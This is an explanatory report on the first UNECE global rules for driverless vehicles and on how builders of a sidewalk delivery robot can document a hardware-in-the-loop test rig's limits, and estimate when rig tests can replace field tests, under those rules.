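On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it does not automatically become US law. Both texts concern road vehicles and would probably not apply to a pavement robot, but its builders can borrow the method.

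Manufacturers have to demonstrate safety through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet credibility criteria, and monitor their vehicles after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). The rules contain few fixed tests. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring in service and its safety case, as Japan's representative explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's reading of the draft, adds that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests if the evidence doesn't convince them.

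Paragraph 5.2.1.8.1 of the global text, added by the June amendments, applies most directly to a HIL rig. It requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A toolchain is the set of programs that produce a simulated test, so on a HIL rig it would include the plant model and the renderer.

London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* lists test-bench procedures alongside simulation and real driving as sources of evidence under the draft amendment. Manufacturers must document their assumptions, sources of uncertainty and estimates of numerical error, and explain any mismatch between simulated and real results. The draft sets no required level of realism, but the quality of the simulation must be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and gains if manufacturers think they need better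 ones, but on scope and limitations his account matches the amendment's wording.

For the delivery robot, the rig's file might list the plant model as valid from 0 to 3 m/s on dry paving, with stops within 9 cm of real ones, and the images as valid in daylight. It would list wet leaves, rain on the lens and people's reactions as outside the rig's scope. The allocation table has these same rows marked for track or field testing, so one document can record both the rig's limits and where each condition is tested.

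The official guidance on how to apply the rules is not yet final. The forum received a version in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date. Under proposals from the spring drafting sessions, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor may run confirmatory tests virtually but is expected to stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. By that principle, nobody could settle the wet-leaves question on the delivery robot's rig. If a vehicle is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's real-world tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer has to find the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer also has to provide evidence, before approval, of how it dealt with the problem.

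Root causes are harder to find in a network that turns images directly into driving commands. In October 2026, Japan proposed a review of how the rules should treat these end-to-end systems, citing their opaque decisions and the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour (listed on GlobalAutoRegs). The delivery robot steers with such a network. Its builders can change the input on the rig and see how the steering changes, but they may never be able to explain the result in terms of rules that someone wrote.

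### Replacing real tests with rig tests

The rules require both simulated and real tests but leave open how far simulated tests can replace real ones. Supporters of replacement point to the distance that road testing would have to cover. Zenzic (2022), a British organisation that promotes self-driving vehicles, argued that testing by distance on real roads can hardly provide the evidence needed, and favoured purpose-built scenarios, run in both virtual and physical environments. One rig can run 2,880 thirty-second scenarios in a day, while a track team might manage 40. The rig can also simulate a child stepping out 1.2 m in front of the robot, which would be too dangerous to test with a real child.

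Simulation is also more repeatable than real runs, so it takes fewer runs to detect a small change. Suppose a software change moves the robot's path by 5 mm, and real runs vary with a standard deviation of 33 mm, as they did for the small car in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*. The builders would need about 680 real runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. In simulation, where that car's runs hardly varied, a few would be enough.

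Opponents reply that a rig is repeatable because it leaves out much of what varies in reality, and that the omitted variation may cause the failures. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' model-car experiment, for example, more simulated runs of the modular system would only have produced more false passes.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many causes of failure nobody has yet put on the rig. The builders can estimate this from their field logs with a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for codebreaking. They sort the failures by cause and count the causes that have occurred exactly once, $n_1$, among $n$ failures in total. The probability that the next failure will have a cause they have never seen is roughly

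$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

Suppose attendants stop the delivery robots 24 times in 500 hours of limited service, and nine of those stops have causes that occurred only once. The chance that the next stop has a new cause is about 9/24, or 38%, and a new cause appears about every 500/9 ≈ 56 hours. Replacing field tests with rig tests at that point would be too risky. If there have been 80 stops after 2,000 hours, and only four have causes that occurred only once, the chance falls to about 5% and a new cause appears about every 500 hours. The builders then know the causes of most failures, and tests for the causes they have modelled and checked can move to the rig.

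The estimate does not include false passes from causes that the rig is supposed to cover. To look for these, the builders can randomly pick ten scenarios that the robot passed on the rig and run them on the track before each release. If one pass in five were false, the ten runs would have an 89% chance of revealing at least one, provided that the real robot always failed the scenarios with false passes.

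The estimate also holds only for conditions like those in which the builders collected the logs. A 5% figure from a dry summer doesn't apply to the first frost, so the attendants should go back to walking beside the robots then.
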